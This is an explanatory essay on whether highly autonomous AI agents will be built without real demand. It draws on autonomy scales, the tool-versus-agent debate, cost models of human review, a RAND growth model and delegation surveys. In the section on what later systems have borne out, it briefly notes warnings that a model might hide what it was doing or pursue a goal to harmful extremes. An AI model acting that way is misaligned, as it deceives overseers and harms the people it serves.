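# Will highly autonomous AI agents be built even if nobody really wants them?

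## What does it mean to say that nobody wants autonomous agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions itself, such as running code, sending messages or buying things. Developers build most current agents by connecting a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to software that lets it act. A tool AI only answers, predicts or advises, and leaves every action to a person. The same model can be used as either. A chatbot that recommends a flight is a tool AI, but it becomes an agent once it can buy the ticket.

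Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, write that the marketing of agents as the next big advance in AI began at the end of 2024. That marketing has continued. On its product page, OpenAI promotes *GPT-6 Astra*, a 2026 flagship model, as a system customers can delegate tasks to with more confidence than before. Some people doubt that customers will delegate much. They argue that agents able to do long, open-ended work unsupervised will stay rare because few people want them, even if engineers can make them. Their opponents reply that such agents will come anyway, because somebody will pay for them or because competition will leave rivals no choice. Both sides use the words "autonomous", "want" and "built" loosely, and evidence can't settle the dispute until they are defined.

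### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is how much an AI system does between one human decision and the next. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it similarly, as how far an agent is designed to operate without involving its user. But the user can be another AI system, so an agent that reports at every step to a supervising agent would have low autonomy under that definition, even though no human decides anything. Counting only human decisions avoids this problem.

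Autonomy differs from capability. A strong model that must ask permission before each step has little autonomy, while a simple program that runs calculations in the background all day has a lot. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, because developers can give the same model with the same software more or less of it. If they are right, better models are not automatically more autonomous, and it makes sense to ask whether anyone wants autonomy.

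Graded scales of automation long predate language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank designed for remote-controlled undersea work, and adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels for today's agents. Each of the five levels is defined by the role left to the user. The table applies them to one task, a two-day visit to a client in Lisbon, with tool AI added at the top for comparison.

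| Level | Role of the person | Booking the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Sole actor | The system lists flights and hotels that fit the dates. The traveller compares them and makes every booking. |
| 1 | Operator | The traveller plans the trip and runs the search. On command, the agent fills in a form or reserves a seat. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent books the flights while the traveller picks a hotel near the client. The traveller can edit the plan or take over at any time. |
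| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and books, and asks about preferences on the way, such as whether to fly on Sunday night or at dawn on Monday. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent makes the choices. It stops only where it cannot go on alone or where the traveller has asked for a veto, for instance on payments above €500. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent books everything, and rebooks if the airline cancels. The traveller can read the log and switch the agent off, but cannot otherwise step in. |

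Level 1 includes both tool AI and agents, since some systems at that level only make suggestions. Feng and colleagues think that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions where human intervention would make the result worse, or where the agent works in a closed environment and cannot affect the outside world.

Mitchell and colleagues grade the software rather than the role of the user. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, as when the program prints a list of hotels and stops. At the second level, the model chooses between branches of the program, and at the third it chooses which function to run and with what inputs, such as a flight search for particular dates. At the fourth, it decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the top level, it writes and runs new code, for example to get a fare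 from a website the developers hadn't connected it to. The scale is a good guide to what an agent could do if something went wrong, which is what concerns Mitchell and colleagues, but a poorer guide to autonomy in the sense above. A coding assistant that writes and runs a script while an engineer approves each step comes close to the top level, yet it does very little between human decisions.

Neither scale measures breadth or duration. An agent that books trips can be at level 5 even though it handles only one kind of errand and finishes within minutes. The dispute is about highly autonomous agents, meaning those that can be given broad goals in many fields and work on them for days or longer without anyone approving their steps.

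### What agents can do in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates agents by their "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that an agent completes with a given probability, often 50%. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of recent models at about a working week and its doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the software tasks behind its original chart are much cleaner than most paid work. Results are weaker where success depends on judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a November update, describes tests of public models on skills that matter for AI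 research. One task was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The research institute Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

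Agents can already work unsupervised for long stretches when the task is well specified and a computer can check the answer. METR tests them this way, leaving the agent alone in a test environment until it finishes or reaches a limit. A highly autonomous agent would also have to choose sensible subgoals across many fields, and the evidence that agents can do this is much less favourable. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks from September, lists fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation. Their scarcity today is therefore little evidence about demand, because no one has yet been able to buy a good one.

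### Three things "nobody wants it" can mean

Private demand for agents is easy to confuse with collective preference. Private demand is what a person, firm or state would pay for an agent, taking what everyone else does as given. Collective preference is about which world people would choose if they could decide for everyone at once, such as one with or without agents. Someone may think that even perfectly obedient agents would spoil the future by leaving people nothing to discover or invent for themselves, and still buy one to do their accounts, because refusing would not bring back the world they prefer.

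Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in fully autonomous agents and many foreseeable harms, and they recommend systems that keep some human control. Their recommendation concerns which systems should exist. But they also find that as an agent's autonomy increases, it helps more because it needs less guidance, and it can save more time if it is accurate. An individual buyer could read the same analysis as a reason to pay for a more autonomous agent.

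Some notation helps separate the possible meanings of "nobody wants it". Let *b*(*s*) be the most a typical buyer would pay for a highly autonomous agent when a share *s* of comparable buyers already has one, and let *p* be the agent's price.

The simplest reading is that no one would pay for an agent. Then *b*(*s*) is below *p* for every *s*, and use stays near zero however many rivals have one. This still depends on the price, since people who would not pay €1,000 a month might pay €10. A forecast that agents will stay rare for this reason therefore has to hold at future prices as well as today's.

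Another reading is that each buyer would pay for an agent only because others have one. Here *b*(0) is below *p*, but *b*(*s*) rises above *p* once *s* passes some threshold. Job applications are an example. While everyone writes a few applications by hand, an agent that sends out hundreds may not be worth its price. Once most applicants have one, employers receive far too many applications, and a person without an agent has little chance of being noticed. Every applicant now pays for an agent, though all of them might prefer the earlier situation. This is a product market trap, a market in which people buy a product because others have it, though they would prefer that it did not exist. The trap is a coordination failure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists such failures among the things that make AI risks worse, because they can block collective action even when everyone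 agrees on the problem. On this reading, we should expect use to be either very low or very high. Nobody has a reason to go first, so use may stay low for years, until a subsidised launch or a group of enthusiasts pushes it past the threshold.

Another possible reading is that people want the results but are indifferent or averse to the autonomy. Suppose supervised and unsupervised agents deliver the same result at the same price. Supervision takes time and attention that the buyer values at *c*. Going without it means giving up control, which is uncomfortable, and risking damage from mistakes that no one catches. If the buyer values the discomfort and expected damage together at *d*, they pick the unsupervised agent whenever *d* is smaller than *c*. If approving each step of the Lisbon trip takes an hour that the traveller values at €40, and handing it over feels like a loss of €20, the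 traveller hands it over and still dislikes doing so. On this reading, use grows task by task, first where checking is tedious and mistakes do little harm. It stays low where mistakes do serious harm, and where people enjoy making the choice, as many do when they plan a holiday. Surveys could find a majority against autonomy the whole time that use is growing.

The sceptics' forecast follows directly only from the first meaning. Under the second, it holds until something tips the market towards autonomous agents, and under the third, it holds for only some tasks. Evidence that people dislike autonomous agents is compatible with all three meanings, so it does not show which is true.

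### Rival predictions

In economics and engineering, a binding constraint is the factor that currently limits an outcome, so relaxing any other factor changes little. The dispute is largely about which constraint is binding for the use of highly autonomous agents.

If low demand is what limits the use of autonomous agents, use will stay low even as agents become reliable. If unreliability is the limit, use will rise as reliability improves. If competition drives adoption, use will rise but approval will not, and buyers will tend to explain their purchases by pointing to what others have done. The last two explanations can both be true, since a rival's agents are a threat only if they work. We can tell them apart by whether people become happier with agents as they use them more.

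Several things can spoil this test, starting with counting agents instead of measuring their autonomy. Millions of people could adopt level 2 agents, approving and correcting their work as they go, without any of them wanting level 5. Such a boom would even fit the sceptics' view that people want help but also want to keep making the decisions. The useful measure is how much work agents do between human decisions, and in how many fields.

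Reliability is also hard to measure, and an error here can make a technical obstacle look like a lack of interest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how AI performs in use inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may have other causes, and Naam addresses the objection that some of the real tasks were impossible. But someone who saw benchmark scores rise quickly while firms kept their agents under close supervision might conclude that the firms did not want autonomy, when in fact the agents were failing at the firms' own work.

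Slow adoption can also make demand look weaker than it is. A firm may need years to reorganise its work around a new technology, so low use in the first year or two after agents become reliable would not show a lack of demand. The sceptics' prediction can be tested only once agents have been highly reliable on real work for some time and are affordable.

### Building one and deploying many

Deployment means putting a system to real use, inside or outside the company that made it. Wide deployment needs many buyers, but a single developer can build a highly autonomous agent if it has the money, the skill and a reason, and that reason need not involve customers.

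At least one developer has announced something close to this aim. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an "automated research intern" that the company already uses for well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The announcement shows that OpenAI wants long-running agents for its own work, whatever the public thinks of them. OpenAI says the automated researcher will work under human supervision, so it is not promising level 5.

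A lack of buyers can keep highly autonomous agents rare without anyone deciding that they should be. To prevent the first one from being built, every developer able to build it would have to either have no use for it or practise restraint, which means deciding not to develop or use a technology they would have benefited from. Weak demand would leave a willing developer with less money from customers to train new models, but this would probably slow the work more than stop it.

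## Is an autonomous agent worth more than a tool that advises?

The same model can often serve as a tool AI or an agent, so private demand for autonomy depends on how much more a system is worth when it acts than when it only advises. Writers on AI risk have argued about tools and agents since 2012, before anyone could buy a general-purpose version of either. They mostly asked which was safer and which would come first, but their answers depend on what each is worth.

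### The case for tools

Karnofsky (2012) brought the distinction between tools and agents into the debate, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow, adjust or ignore it.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step programs. Both first calculate which action would score best on some measure, given the data they have. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can replace execution with explanation wherever they can separate the two steps, which he thought was possible in nearly all modern software. He concluded that a very capable tool AI would be "extraordinarily useful", and that people should expect general AI to take this form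 by default.

If Karnofsky is right, the agent is no smarter than the tool, and it is worth more only because it saves someone the work of reading the advice and acting on it. That work is trivial for a driver choosing a route, but for a firm that makes thousands of small decisions an hour, it could be most of the cost of making them. Karnofsky didn't estimate this saving. He considered the objection that developers would build agents to gain power before their rivals, but he replied that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, and so conceded that some people might want them.

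Drexler (2019) made a more economic argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*, in a chapter titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. Drexler points out that buyers pay for services, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. No single service needs every ability, so a collection of specialised systems can provide all the services. When customers want something new, AI systems that help with research and engineering can develop it. Combining all these abilities in one agent that rewrites itself would add difficulty and danger without adding any service. With separate components, engineers can also test each part alone, reuse the reliable ones and have independent systems check each other's work.

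This is a good argument against a single self-modifying agent, but it has less bearing on autonomy. A self-driving car is one of Drexler's services and also an AI agent, since nobody approves each turn. His collection includes a service that coordinates the others behind one interface, and he expects it to do what people had hoped a well-behaved AGI agent would do. A customer who gives that interface a broad goal and leaves it alone for a week is using a highly autonomous agent, however many components it has. Drexler does expect people to stay involved, arguing that human oversight adds value in design work and that competition gives little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI.

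He still thinks that someone will probably build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to, and that advanced AI services would make the job easier. A later forum post, *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, similarly argues that anyone who can build well-behaved general AI could probably use the same methods to build badly behaved agents, whether or not the original system contained tool AIs.

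### The case for agents

In the main reply to Karnofsky, an essay called *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern argues that agents are cheaper to use and better at learning.

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. Suppose an AI system takes 50 minutes to prepare a batch of orders and a person takes 10 minutes to check them. If the system becomes ten times faster, the job falls from 60 minutes to 15, and the person now accounts for two-thirds of it. No further improvement in the AI can bring the total below 10 minutes. As the AI gets faster, removing the person therefore saves a larger share of the total time. In high-frequency trading, where programs compete to react fastest, a human who causes half the delay would limit any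 speedup to a factor of two. Gwern thinks no profitable firm in that business could accept this.

People can also make the results worse. In advanced chess, where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly chose among moves the computer suggested, which still helped them win. According to Gwern, human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games from around 2007. The players' role has since shrunk mostly to preparing openings.

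Gwern concludes that "autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market want". People want directions, for example, only because they want to arrive. This argument is convincing for errands but less so where people value making the choice themselves, as with the holiday planners mentioned earlier. Gwern expects buyers to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse than tools, but accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing at once could slow or stop adoption.

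Gwern argues that a system learns faster if it can choose what to look at. Suppose it must find the temperature at which a material fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. Testing random temperatures takes on the order of 1,000 trials, while testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time takes 10. In simple problems like this one, reducing the error to *ε* takes on the order of log(1/*ε*) trials instead of 1/*ε*. Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. It reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves, and became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions absent from the human games.

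Gwern adds that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except give advice. This argument assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when not to act. It also leaves out the agent's price and the damage it does while learning, both of which a buyer has to consider.

Even if agents do learn better, users may not want them to act unsupervised. A Go program that learned by playing can later suggest moves to a person, who decides whether to make them. Many of the "actions" that Gwern lists also take place inside a single calculation, as when a neural network gives more weight to the most relevant words in a question. A chatbot that does this is still a tool AI. Agents keep their advantage in everyday use mainly when they have to gather their own information, by searching a database or running an experiment. Karnofsky's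 tool normally works with the data it is given, but he would let it collect data in safe, predetermined ways. He would also drop human review of particular steps once they had proved reliable, and a tool that did enough of this would be an agent.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak has given another answer to the claim about intelligence. He argues that most of the intelligence can be in models that are not agents, and that a fairly simple agent could consult a powerful model whenever it needed one. If so, nobody needs to build a highly intelligent agent to have highly intelligent AI. But this doesn't affect Gwern's argument about cost, because somebody still has to act on the model's answers.

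### What later systems have borne out

Karnofsky was right that a very capable general system could be a tool. The first widely used chatbots answered questions and left the user to act on the answers. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a forum discussion from 2023, one participant credited him with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate, because people were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could for the economic value. The marketing of agents since then supports that judgement.

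Karnofsky relied on advice being easy to separate from action, but this also helped agents, because developers could turn a good tool into an agent by letting it carry out its own suggestions. Such agents also fit Barak's picture, since most of their intelligence is in the language model. But developers now train their leading models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives rewards for success, much as Gwern expected. Drexler was less accurate about structure. He expected many specialised components, but one general model now writes code, plans trips and summarises contracts.

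One old reason to prefer tools, that an agent might pursue its goal to harmful extremes, has become weaker. In a thought experiment, an AI told to fill a cauldron floods the room because extra water makes it more certain that the cauldron is full. Participants in the 2023 discussion pointed out that ChatGPT usually interprets requests with common sense, and that a robot built on a similar model would probably fill the cauldron and stop. Others warned that a model might hide what it was doing, or that someone might train a system to pursue a simple goal regardless of the consequences.

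AI that acts has so far done well in the market, but this does not mean buyers want it to act unsupervised. OpenAI's "automated research intern", for instance, works under human direction.

### Carlsmith's estimate of the incentives

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that there will be strong incentives to build advanced AI agents. It considers systems that outperform the best people at some powerful kind of work, such as science or military strategy, make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that such systems would become possible and affordable by 2070, and an 80% chance that, if they did, there would be strong incentives to build them. This implies a 52% chance of both.

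His main reason is that planning is useful. Running an experiment, selling a product and winning an election all involve choosing actions by their likely results, often with little room for trial and error. He gives less weight to the possibility that training planners is the most efficient way to get AI that learns new tasks from little data, or that planning will emerge in systems trained for something else.

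Carlsmith counts all of these as incentives and explains why with an analogy. If the cheapest way to make tables is to use flammable wood, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay as much or more for tables that don't burn. Most homes may end up with a flammable table although nobody wants one. AI agents could spread in the same way if they were cheaper to make than equally good tools.

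Most of Carlsmith's remaining 20% is the chance that planning of this kind is less useful than it seems. He notes that AI has often performed tasks without an ability that people use for them. Self-driving cars, for example, manage with little understanding of their surroundings. Specialised systems might also divide the work. One could propose business plans, another could predict their earnings, and a third could judge whether a panel of people would find them legal and ethical. But he points out that these systems may together behave like a planner even if none of them does so alone.

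The 80% doesn't estimate demand for autonomy, because a planner in Carlsmith's sense may only answer questions, which would make it a tool AI as defined above. It could plan which evidence to consult before giving a forecast, and leave every decision about acting on the forecast to its user. Carlsmith suggests that people could keep doing some subtasks, including oversight, as a check on the AI, but he expects growing pressure to remove people as AI gets faster and they slow it down more. How strong that pressure becomes depends on how much delay and expense a human check adds and how much harm it prevents.

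### When does human review pay?

Consider an agent that takes many similar actions, such as paying invoices. Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong and *L* the loss if it is. Let *r* be the cost of having a person review one action, and let *c* now stand for the share of errors that the reviewer catches. Without review, the expected loss per action is *p*·*L*. With review, the buyer pays *r* and still bears the errors that the reviewer misses, which cost (1 − *c*)·*p*·*L* on average. Review is therefore cheaper when

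*r* + (1 − *c*)·*p*·*L* < *p*·*L*,

which simplifies to

*c*·*p*·*L* > *r*.

Suppose a wrong payment costs $200, a reviewer catches 90% of errors, and each review takes one minute of a person paid $30 an hour, or $0.50. If the agent gets 0.5% of payments wrong, review prevents 0.9 × 0.005 × $200 = $0.90 of losses per payment, which is more than it costs. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, review prevents only $0.18, which is less than it costs. Review breaks even at about one error in 360 payments. A buyer who prefers supervised systems but watches costs will stop reviewing payments at around that error rate.

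The 90% catch rate is an assumption, and real reviewers may catch far fewer errors, especially when errors are rare. If they catch half, review doesn't break even until the error rate reaches 0.5%. Any profit lost while waiting for approval also counts toward *r*. In high-frequency trading, that loss can make review cost more than it saves at almost any error rate.

Reviewers can also block actions that were correct. If they do this to a share *f* of correct actions, at a cost of *M* each time, review pays only when

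*c*·*p*·*L* > *r* + *f*·(1 − *p*)·*M*.

Suppose a reviewer stops 1% of correct payments, and each delay costs $20. If the agent gets 0.1% of payments wrong, the reviewer prevents $0.18 of losses per payment and causes about $0.20 in delay costs. The firm would do better without this reviewer even if the reviews were free. Advanced chess seems to have reached this point when human mistakes began to decide games.

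Rare, very large losses can reverse the result. Suppose the agent still makes ordinary $200 errors 0.1% of the time, but one payment in a million causes a $1 million loss, perhaps by emptying an account. That adds $1 to the expected loss per payment. If the reviewer catches 90% of these errors too, review is worth $0.18 + $0.90 = $1.08 per payment, which again exceeds its cost.

The table compares these cases, with each review costing $0.50 and no correct payments blocked.

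| Situation | Losses prevented per payment | Does review pay? |
|---|---:|---|
| 0.5% of payments wrong, 90% of errors caught | $0.90 | Yes |
| 0.1% wrong, 90% caught | $0.18 | No |
| 0.5% wrong, 50% caught | $0.50 | Breaks even |
| 0.1% wrong, 90% caught, plus a one-in-a-million loss of $1 million | $1.08 | Yes |
| The same, but the firm can lose at most $100,000 | $0.27 to the firm | No |

A manager who relied on the firm's own records would probably stop reviewing payments too early, because after 100,000 payments there is still about a 90% chance that the million-dollar error has never happened. Even a manager who knows the true odds may not pay for review, as the last row shows. If the firm has only $100,000 to lose, someone else bears the other $900,000, so the firm doesn't gain from review even though it would be worthwhile overall.

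Firms can also review only the riskiest actions. Suppose a filter can pick out the riskiest 1% of payments, and all the million-dollar errors fall among them. Each of those payments then has a one-in-10,000 chance of such an error, and reviewing it costs $0.50 and prevents $90 of expected losses. The other 99% can go through unreviewed. This is something like level 4 autonomy, where the agent makes the choices but a person approves a few of them. It works only if the filter can identify dangerous actions beforehand, which is easier for a large payment than for a harmless-looking change to a company's software.

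The formula also gives a small chance of ruin the same weight as frequent small losses with the same average. Many buyers would pay extra to avoid ruin, especially if copies of the same agent could all fail together. For them, review remains worthwhile at lower error rates than the formula implies.

### RAND's model of economic growth

Agents could save on review and, if they can do research, also speed up the growth of the whole economy. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, compares two imaginary futures. In Tool World, AI only helps people work better. In Agent World, AI systems can replace workers and researchers, and multiply as computing power grows.

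Output in the model depends on capital, labour and technology. In Tool World only people supply labour, while in Agent World AI agents supply it too, each doing the work of between 1 and 10 people. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy has and how many agents each unit can run. Each year the economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of its output on new hardware, whose price falls by 15% a year until it reaches a floor. Starting sometime between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents may also grow faster than the amount of hardware, as computing gets cheaper.

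Technology improves through research, and new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. The largest difference between the two worlds is in how much research gets done:

Tool World: research effort = (1 + ψ_tool)·L_human

Agent World: research effort = L_human + ψ_agent·L_AI

Here L_human is the number of human researchers and L_AI is the number of AI researchers. ψ_tool is the boost that a tool gives each human researcher, between 0.1 and 0.9. ψ_agent is the output of one AI researcher relative to that of one human researcher. It is at least 1, with an upper limit of 10 in one part of the report and 20 in another.

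If there are 100 human researchers, tools with a boost of 0.5 raise their effort to the equivalent of 150 people, and the largest boost allowed raises it only to 190. If Agent World adds 1,000 AI researchers to the original 100 people, and each AI does the work of two people, total effort is 100 + 2 × 1,000 = 2,100, and it keeps rising as the economy adds hardware.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from their ranges. Growth averaged 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, against 1.8% without AI. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times the size of Tool World's.

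A few runs with explosive growth pull these averages up. The median gap in growth was 2.6 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.8. If growth rose from 2.0% to 4.6% for 20 years, the economy would be about 1.7 times as large as it would have been otherwise. That is still a large gain, but less than half of what the average implies.

In about 2% of runs Tool World grew faster, by an average of 0.1 points. The research equations give the boost from tools only to researchers in Tool World, which may explain this. Tool World therefore does more research whenever ψ_tool·L_human is greater than ψ_agent·L_AI. With ψ_tool at 0.5 and ψ_agent at 5, this happens if there are fewer than 10 AI researchers for every 100 human ones. In reality, people who had agents could keep using tools, so Tool World's faster growth in these runs may be an artefact of the model.

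Growth improves only slightly when agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, and Sytsma calls the gains marginal even at shares of 10% to 50%. When the share reaches 90%, the advantage over Tool World becomes very large by 2045, though Sytsma's report variously puts it at more than 15, 25 and 30 points a year. Sytsma infers that cautious, partial adoption might miss most of the benefit.

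That inference is doubtful. Part of the jump comes from measuring agents as a share of the workforce. Going from 50% to 90% means going from one agent per human researcher to nine, and at 99% there are 99. The share also depends on other features of each run, such as how many agents the hardware can support. Runs that reach 90% tend to be those in which agents are cheap and plentiful, so they don't show what a country with expensive agents would gain by using them more widely.

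The comparison rests on assumptions that favour agents. The model assumes that the number of people limits growth in Tool World, which is why Sytsma calls the faster growth of Agent World unsurprising. It also assumes that agents are safe and do what people intend, and that workers they replace move smoothly into other roles. Every agent is assumed to be at least as productive as an average worker, although Sytsma concedes that existing systems may be less productive. Human and AI workers are perfect substitutes in Agent World, but some studies of current AI find that they complement each other. If that remained true, a shortage of people would slow growth in Agent World too.

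The growth gap also depends heavily on guesses. The number of agents that a unit of hardware can support affects it more than any other uncertain input, and the highest value for that number is 1,000 times the lowest. The report labels this number "highly speculative", along with the productivity of agents in ordinary work and in research, and labels the date and speed of self-replication "pure speculation".

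Sytsma also calculates that Tool World's other benefits, such as greater safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual output to make up for its slower growth until 2045, depending on how strongly society dislikes risk. Sytsma considers this a low threshold if agents could cause a catastrophe, so the model does not show that society should choose agents, even though it assumes they are safe.

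Sytsma's model also doesn't show that anyone would buy autonomous agents. It compares what two whole societies produce, while a buyer considers only its own costs and benefits. A firm won't buy a $100,000 research agent that makes a discovery worth $10 million to the world if the firm can capture only $50,000 of that value. The same firm may well buy a $20,000 agent to replace a clerk who costs $60,000, even if this adds little to national output. Spending on AI hardware is an input that Sytsma draws at random from a range, so the results already assume that people will pay for agents. Governments may be an exception, since a state that wants faster growth or more power than its rivals could act on forecasts like these and pay for agents that no firm would buy.

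## Do people and firms want autonomous agents?

A buyer who cared only about money would stop reviewing an agent's actions once errors became rare or cheap enough. Real buyers may also distrust the agent, dislike giving up control or enjoy the work it would take over. Many surveys since 2025 have covered these preferences, and several agents have been on the market long enough for researchers to see how people use them. The results depend heavily on the task and, in polls, on the wording of the question.

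### What workers say about their own tasks

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations. Between January and May 2025, the workers rated a total of 844 computer-based tasks from their own jobs, such as analysing a loan applicant's credit data. The researchers first asked them to consider whether they enjoyed each task and whether they feared losing their jobs. The workers then rated, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely), how much they would want an AI system to do the task if it could do all of it.

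The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of all tasks, but for only 17.1% of those in arts, design and media. Only 7.1% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6.2% averaged 2 or less. An average near 3 can hide disagreement, and the averages are imprecise because each task had only about eight ratings. Among workers who were open to automating a task, 69% said it would free up time for more valuable work. Workers were slightly less enthusiastic about automating tasks they enjoyed and tasks where they feared for their jobs.

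Shao and colleagues also introduced a Human Agency Scale, which grades tasks by how much human involvement they need:

- H1: the AI handles the task alone.
- H2: the AI needs minimal human input to do its best.
- H3: the AI and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the AI needs human input to succeed.
- H5: the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement.

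The scale runs opposite to Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy, so H1 is closest to their level 5. Workers and 52 AI experts both rated the tasks on the scale. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and less for the rest. Equal partnership was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. The experts thought AI could already do most tasks alone in 16 occupations, including computer programmers and travel agents.

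Shao and colleagues interpret the gap as a preference for human agency that could cause friction as AI improves, but the wording of their question makes this uncertain. They asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is a question about what AI can do. A worker who thought AI unreliable would choose H4 even if they would gladly hand the task to a system that worked. In interviews, 28% of the workers expressed fears or other negative feelings about AI. Of these, 45% doubted its accuracy or ability, while 23% feared it would replace them. If doubts about reliability explain much of the gap, it should narrow as agents improve and workers notice.

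Workers also rarely decide what software their employer buys. The employer pays for the hours they spend supervising an agent but doesn't lose the satisfaction they get from doing the task themselves, so it may want agents to have more autonomy than its workers would like.

### What people would hand over in everyday life

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) extended the question beyond paid work in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each person considered one randomly chosen scenario from each area, giving 2,601 answers. The researchers mainly asked how much of the task the person would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

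People wanted the AI to do none of the task in 16.0% of answers, "a little" in 17.7%, "a moderate amount" in 25.6%, "a lot" in 25.8% and the entire task in 15.0%. The researchers scored these answers from 0 for none to 4 for the entire task, and also asked how much people would pay for an automated version.

| Area | Average automation wanted (0–4) | Median one-time payment | Median monthly payment |
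|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Travel | 2.40 | $5 | $3 |
| Communication | 2.37 | $6.50 | $5 |
| Learning | 2.26 | $10 | $5 |
| Household | 2.09 | $10 | $5 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | $10 | $5 |
| Workplace | 1.96 | $15 | $8.99 |
| Physical health | 1.95 | $10 | $5 |
| Creative work | 1.93 | $10 | $5 |
| Mental health | 1.51 | $5 | $2 |

People would not necessarily pay most for the automation they want most. They most wanted help with travel but would pay little for it, perhaps because free websites already provide much of that help. They would pay most for help at work, though they wanted less automation there than in travel. In about 30% of answers, people said they would pay nothing.

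These amounts look small beside a typical subscription, but a general agent could do many tasks. The medians for one task from each area add up to about $44 a month, so someone might pay $20 a month for an agent even if no single task was worth that much to them. This total is only a rough guide, because medians can't strictly be added and people often say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually would.

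The researchers conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which an AI does much of the work while a person stays involved or keeps the final say. One participant wanted an agent to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes", which corresponds to Feng and colleagues' level 4. Of 2,156 written answers about how the AI should work, 66.2% asked for help or collaboration, 48.0% asked it to carry out the task, and 25.6% asked for both. Only 8.8% explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or override what it did. The question didn't prompt people to mention this right, so those who left it out may still want it. But the answers are better evidence that people want both help and execution than that they insist on a veto.

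Trust was closely associated with how much automation people wanted. Each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, went with about 0.47 points more desired automation, after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Worry that automation would make life less fulfilling had a much weaker association, with each point of worry going with about 0.08 points less. People also wanted more automation if they expected to save money or had already used AI for the task, while concern about privacy had no measurable association. If people trust AI more when it is more reliable, more of them should be willing to use better agents. But these are correlations, and people may trust AI more because they already like automation. The sample also leans towards enthusiasts, since 62% had a positive view of AI.

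### Why polls about shopping disagree

Polls have found that anywhere from 4% to 74% of people would let AI buy things for them. Most of the sponsors have a commercial interest in the answer, but much of the variation comes from differences in the questions they asked.

The consulting firm Accenture surveyed more than 25,000 consumers in 16 countries. According to Chain Store Age, 74% were open to an agent handling tasks such as renewing subscriptions if they stayed in full control, and 32% would let it make the final purchasing decision before they paid. Hale (2026) adds in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* that only one in ten trusted agents to complete transactions without their approval. Someone could cite the survey as evidence that most people want shopping agents or that hardly anyone does, depending on which figure they chose.

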